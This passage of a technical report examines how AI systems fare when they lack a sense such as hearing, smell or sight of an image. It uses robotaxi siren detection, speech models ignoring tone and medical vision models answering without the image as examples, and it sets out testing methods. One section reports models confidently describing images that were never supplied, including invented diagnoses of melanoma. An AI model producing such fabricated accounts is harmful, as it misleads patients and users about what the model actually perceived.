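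The company can also narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Suppose 400 of the 500 trips in which the siren matters are on routes near hospitals and fire stations, and these routes account for a tenth of all trips. Avoiding them would prevent eight incidents, the same as the net gain from the microphone, without any false alarms. But the company would lose a tenth of its trips, and people near hospitals may need the service most.

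Another option is to keep a person on site who has the missing sense, such as a safety driver or a nurse, and who has the authority, attention and time to act. The Scottish Law Commission, in proposals for self-driving cars, concluded that the person in charge shouldn't have to respond to events such as a tyre blow-out or an emergency vehicle unless the car issues a request to take over. That is reasonable if the car can recognise the event. If it can't detect a siren, it won't issue the request, and the person in charge has no duty to respond even if they hear the siren. A company that relies on people to fill a gap should therefore tell them which cues to listen for and what to do.

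For the remaining channels, the company may accept the risk and monitor it. Monitoring requires evidence from outside the system, such as complaints, dispatch records and interviews after near misses. The interview guide in *Local rationality questions* (Roe, 2024) includes asking people what they were seeing or hearing at the time. An interviewer looking for missing channels should also ask what people smelled, felt or were told by others.

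The team should decide in advance how many incidents would make it reconsider. In the example, the company might accept the lack of a smoke sensor because it expects only one incident per million trips. If that estimate is right and incidents happen independently, there is only about a 1 in 50 chance of four or more in the first million trips. Four incidents would therefore be a good reason to suspect the estimate was too low and to reconsider adding a sensor.

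## Does adding sensors or modalities close the gap?

Adding a sensor gives a system information it lacked, but the system may not use that information, and sometimes the extra input makes its decisions worse. Many speech models still act mostly on a caller's words, and some medical models answer questions about X-rays without using the X-ray. A new sensor helps when developers also train the software to use the signal, tie the signal to an action and check that it changes decisions.

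In theory, more information can't hurt. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone with the first could reproduce the second by discarding information or adding noise. A car with cameras and a microphone can reproduce the input of a car with only cameras by muting the microphone, so its best possible policy is at least as good. In the earlier notation, R(D and V) − R(D) can't be negative.

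Blackwell's result assumes that the decision-maker makes the best use of the information it receives, and that the information is free. A trained model has to learn from a limited number of examples which inputs matter, and it can learn to rely on the wrong ones.

### When one modality crowds out another

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions from about 240,000 video clips. A network given only the picture was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and a measure of motion lowered it to 70.0%. The larger networks could have matched the picture-only network by ignoring the extra inputs, but they didn't learn to.

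The cause was overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere, such as the song in one clip of someone dancing. The part that processed sound overfitted more than the part that processed pictures, so no single training schedule suited both.

Wang and colleagues' remedy gives each modality its own classifier, as well as one for the combination, and weights their training signals in proportion to

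G / O²,

where G is how much the error on held-out examples falls during a stretch of training, and O is how much the gap between held-out and training error grows. Suppose G is 0.4 and O is 0.2 for pictures, while G is 0.2 and O is 0.4 for sound. The weights are then 10 and 1.25, so the picture signal counts eight times as much. With weights recalculated during training, the network with picture and sound reached 75.8%. The sound had been useful all along, but ordinary training had failed to benefit from it.

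Joint training can also leave one modality barely learned. In *Modality Competition* (2022), a network trained on images and text together learned nothing from the images for some categories that an image-only network could partly recognise. A likely reason is that training corrects a network only where it still makes errors. Once the text gives the right answer for most examples, the image part has few errors left to learn from. A robotaxi's microphone could have the same problem, because in the invented siren example the other sensors are enough at 9,999 of 10,000 crossings. Developers could give siren recordings extra weight in training, or train a separate siren detector and write a rule for what the car does when the detector goes off.

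Models can favor text over sound even when both contain words. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models 57,602 examples in which a recording and a written text contradicted each other, and told them to trust the recording. GPT-4o followed the text 23.2% of the time. When Billa replaced the recording with its transcript, so that two texts conflicted, GPT-4o followed the wrong one only 0.9% of the time. Mishearing probably wasn't the main cause, since making models transcribe the recording first increased the errors by 14%. Telling them that the text had been deliberately corrupted reduced the errors by 80%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that also take video, which often favor pictures as well as text over sound.

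### When a model copies its own brake light

Extra information can also mislead a model about why an expert acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A model trained with the dashboard masked has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and drives well.

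The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in simpler tasks by adding the previous action to the model's inputs. In the video game Pong, this made the model better at predicting the expert's moves in held-out recordings but worse at playing. They also cite a driving simulation in which models that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better but averaged more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), although both figures varied widely. Testing on recordings can't reveal this problem because a competent driver is still producing the cue that the model copies.

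A missing channel makes causal confusion more likely. Shao and colleagues describe the hazard as a hidden factor behind both the braking and the light. If the hazard is a siren and the recordings have no sound, the light may be the model's best predictor of braking. A microphone would pick up the siren, which is the actual reason for braking, whereas a sensor on the brake pedal would add another misleading input.

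De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train one network that works with any combination of inputs switched off, then find out which combination to use. Developers can ask an expert what to do in situations where different combinations lead to different actions, or let the network drive with different combinations and compare the results. With 10 inputs there are 1,024 combinations, so the method needs an efficient search, and letting the network drive with a bad combination is safe only in a simulator.

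Adding an input can make a system perform worse, as a recent robotics experiment clearly shows. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controlled by a large model and a small module that learned to correct it from moments when a human operator took over. In a simulated task of placing a pad on a target, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time by itself and 95.0% with the module. When the module also received the large model's planned action, success fell to 40.0%.

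The module had to output the operator's action minus the planned action. If it receives the planned action as input, it can cancel that action exactly, but it then has to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of examples, so it replaces the large model instead of correcting it. The researchers ran few trials, and the extra input reduced performance less by another measure. With that input, the pad covered 50.9% of the target on average, compared with 39.3% for the large model alone and 80.4% for the better module.

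### Do speech models use tone of voice?

Models that take audio directly often answer as if they had only a transcript. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on spoken sentences with neutral words and an emotional tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding a transcript, which contained nothing that wasn't in the recording, raised its score to 41.7% but lowered that of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 34.0% to 19.8%.

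Newer models are good at recognising strong emotion but not mild emotion. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) used 353 tasks, such as maths problems, spoken in a synthetic voice. Each task had four versions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated tone. Seven of the eight models tested, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, recognised acted anger in at least 73% of separate test clips. But when the words were neutral, none labelled the mildly frustrated voice as frustrated more than 3.1% of the time. Ten human listeners judged 65.3% of a sample correctly, so the cue was faint but audible.

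The frustrated tone made no detectable difference to task accuracy for seven of the eight models. Luo and colleagues warn against calling this robustness, because a tone that a model doesn't detect can't affect its answers. They count a model as robust only if it recognises the frustration and still answers equally well. All eight models did so when the frustration was in the wording.

In two models, a simple classifier could use activity in the layers that process sound to tell which of two clips had the frustrated tone 67% and 69% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 61% and 54% by the point where the models answer.

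Mangla tested whether the sound of a call changes what a system does. For each system, he measured how much its score changed when it received the call's audio instead of an exact transcript. He then subtracted the same change for a pipeline whose language model could process only text. Of the 23 systems that could be tested this way, 11 responded to the sound in ways the words did not explain.

Audio helped on average. With only a transcript, the 23 systems carried out the routine request in 54% of the calls where the sound meant they should have protected the caller. Adding audio lowered this rate by 12 percentage points without making needless protective action more frequent. The gains came almost entirely from scenarios whose instructions included a rule for responding to the cue. When Mangla added a missing rule, correct actions rose by about 17 percentage points in both models he tried.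 This is consistent with the Cruise and Zoox recalls, after which the companies changed software rather than sensors.

Describing the tone in writing also helps. In *Hear2Act* (2026), a benchmark of 480 scenarios cited by Mangla, models acted on the speaker's apparent state 39.6% of the time when the text described it, up from 15.3% when it did not.

General instructions are less reliable. Bartelds and colleagues told four systems not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress. They then escalated a frightened customer's bank transfer in 15 of 20 runs, compared with at most one without the instruction, but still ended the call with a crying person in 19 of 20. When the instruction was just to pay attention to the voice, GPT Realtime 2 escalated more often, but it did so equally for calm and frightened customers, in three of five runs each.

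Training can make a model more responsive to background cues. In examples from *ParaBridge* (2026), a model with extra training detects a child in the background and offers family-friendly content, while the original version just answers the request. A few chosen examples don't show how often this works. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models judge emotion better when they can compare a voice with a reference recording. A phone service could use a customer's earlier calls as the reference, but it would have to store voice recordings.

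Many of these tests use synthetic speech, which may affect the results. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), erasing the acoustic information inside a speech model reduced its performance by 15.7% on a task with synthetic speech but only 3.1% on a task with natural speech. The tasks differed in other ways too, but models may rely on tone even less in real calls than in tests.

### Do medical models use the image?

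A high score on questions about medical images doesn't show that a model uses the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing explains some of this. If a model normally scores 60% on questions with five options, random guessing would still score 20%, a third of its usual accuracy.

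The researchers trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same set, it outscored the leading models that received the images, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Guessing can't explain these scores, so the questions themselves must have contained clues to the answers.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. A perfect reader's answer would change whenever only one of the two patients had the finding in question, and would otherwise stay the same. The table shows how often initially correct answers changed.

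| Model | Accuracy with the original X-ray | Answers that changed when they should | Answers that changed when they shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

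The text-only model was more accurate than two models that received the X-ray. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the finding changed, so the image affected them, but not usefully. The three best models used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the evidence reversed.

Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems, all open-weight models, scored between 50% and 73%. The leading commercial models may do better. For instance, when *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks, GPT-4o lost over 25% of its accuracy, while three other models lost less than 10%.

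A model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it used the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the X-ray than when it did not. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested whether a model would change its answer when told of an invented consensus against it. The model changed its answer 94.4% of the time with the real image and 98.1% with a blank one, a difference too small to show which answers came from the image.

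### What visual training changes

Training on images may help a model represent what people know through their senses, but this is different from giving it a sense. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' and people's ratings of 4,442 words. For example, people rated how pleasant a flower is, how much they experience it by smell, and how much through hand movements.

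The study tested whether a model's ratings matched a person's as closely as two people's ratings matched each other. GPT-4 met this standard on all seven general qualities, such as pleasantness, but on only four of the six senses and two of the five types of bodily movement. GPT-3.5, which had no visual training, met it on four of the general qualities and on none of the senses or movements.

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on qualities closely related to vision, such as how easily people can picture something. The strength of that relationship explained 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was only 26% when Xu and colleagues compared Google's Gemini with PaLM, its text-only predecessor. Visual training is a plausible cause, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the analysis covered only 18 qualities.

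Models can also improve on this measure without any new sensory input. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini on people's ratings. The match between the model's pattern of similarities between words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is a perfect match. Taste improved least, and training with a question-and-answer format did little to improve the model's ratings.

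Part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found probably comes from how models are trained to express what they have learned. But even a model that rates the word "smoke" exactly as people do can't detect a fire without data from the building.

### Smell and touch

An electronic nose combines chemical sensors that each respond to many gases with software that recognises the pattern of their responses. It can learn to detect smells such as smoke, solvents or spoiled food. The sensors also react to temperature and humidity, and their responses drift as they age, so the pattern for clean air may change over a year. Good results with one known gas in a laboratory are therefore weak evidence of how well a sensor will work in a street full of exhaust fumes. For a single known danger, such as carbon monoxide, a detector designed for that gas is usually simpler.

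Drift can turn a useful detector into a harmful one. In the earlier invented example, the robotaxi smoke detector would cause as many incidents as it prevented if drift made false alarms nine times as common. The company would need to track false alarms so that it could recalibrate the detector before they became that common.

Touch sensors include pressure pads, vibration sensors and soft robot fingertips with a camera inside that films how the surface bends. They can detect contact, slipping and texture, but the fingertips wear out with use, which changes their readings. Before adding touch sensors, developers should find out how much the robot can improve with its existing ones. Guo, Dong and colleagues had a robot arm insert plugs into sockets, a task in which a person would rely heavily on feel. Two hours of human corrections raised its success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% over 30 attempts,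 even though the correction module received only camera images and the robot's own position and movement. Touch might have helped with the almost half of attempts that still failed, but the experiment didn't test it.

In a hospital, people may be the cheapest source of information about smell or touch. CONCERN already uses nurses' charting as a proxy for what they notice.

### What an added channel costs

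Every new sensor can fail, and its failure may be harder to notice than its absence. Suppose ice covers a robotaxi's microphone. The software receives silence, which normally means no siren is near. Developers of a car without a microphone can make it slow down at blind junctions. If they remove that precaution after adding a microphone to detect sirens, the car will cross at full speed even when the microphone is iced over. The car needs a regular self-test, such as playing a tone and checking that the microphone picks it up, and should go back to driving cautiously if the test fails.

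An input can also fail to arrive, and some models respond as if it had. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, its diagnoses included melanoma and heart attacks. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore still receive a frightening diagnosis.

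Models respond differently to a missing image. Without the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64% of the answers it had originally got right. Developers don't have to rely on the model to detect a missing file, since ordinary code can check that the file has arrived before the model receives the question.

Always-on microphones also raise privacy problems, because they can record passengers and passers-by without their consent. A car could process the sound on board, keep only a label such as "siren, from the left" and delete the recording within seconds. But developers would then have less training data, and crash investigators would have no recording of what the microphone picked up. One compromise is to keep a short recording only after a collision or an emergency stop, although this would lose recordings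 of sirens that the car missed without any immediate consequence.

Rare cues are hard to collect. If a siren matters at 1 crossing in 10,000, a company needs about 10 million crossings to record 1,000 examples. It can instead stage examples, as Waymo did in Arizona, or add siren sounds to ordinary street recordings. Either method can teach the software the peculiarities of a few sirens, so the company should test the software on sirens and streets that it didn't use in training.

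### Checking that a new channel works

A company can test a new channel by removing it, corrupting it and making it conflict with the others, and checking in each case whether the system's decisions change as they should. The table shows these checks for a robotaxi's microphone.

| Check | What the testers do | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Replay approaches to hidden ambulances with the sound muted | The car stops just as often as with the sound on |
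| Corrupt | Add wind or music, or swap in sound from another crossing | The car drives on at full speed when the sound is unusable, or ignores a siren in the swapped recording |
| Set against the others | Play a siren while the cameras show an empty junction, or show flashing lights without a siren | The car always follows the same sensor, even when the other has detected the danger |

The test should use crossings where the siren matters, as in removal trials with people. If the car still stops for hidden ambulances when its audio is muted, it may be relying on a proxy, such as other drivers braking.

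The type of replacement matters too. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares a real image with a blank one, scrambled pixels, no image at all, and an image chosen to be hard to tell apart from the original. A model may decline to answer because an image is blank, yet fail to detect that a similar X-ray shows something different.

Testers should record what the system does as well as what it reports. A car that correctly labels a siren but keeps driving has failed the test, and so has one that brakes for every loud noise. Testers should also let the software drive in a simulator, because a model that brakes whenever its brake light is already on can do very well on recordings of human drivers. The company will need to repeat these tests after each major software update, since retraining can change which inputs a model relies on.
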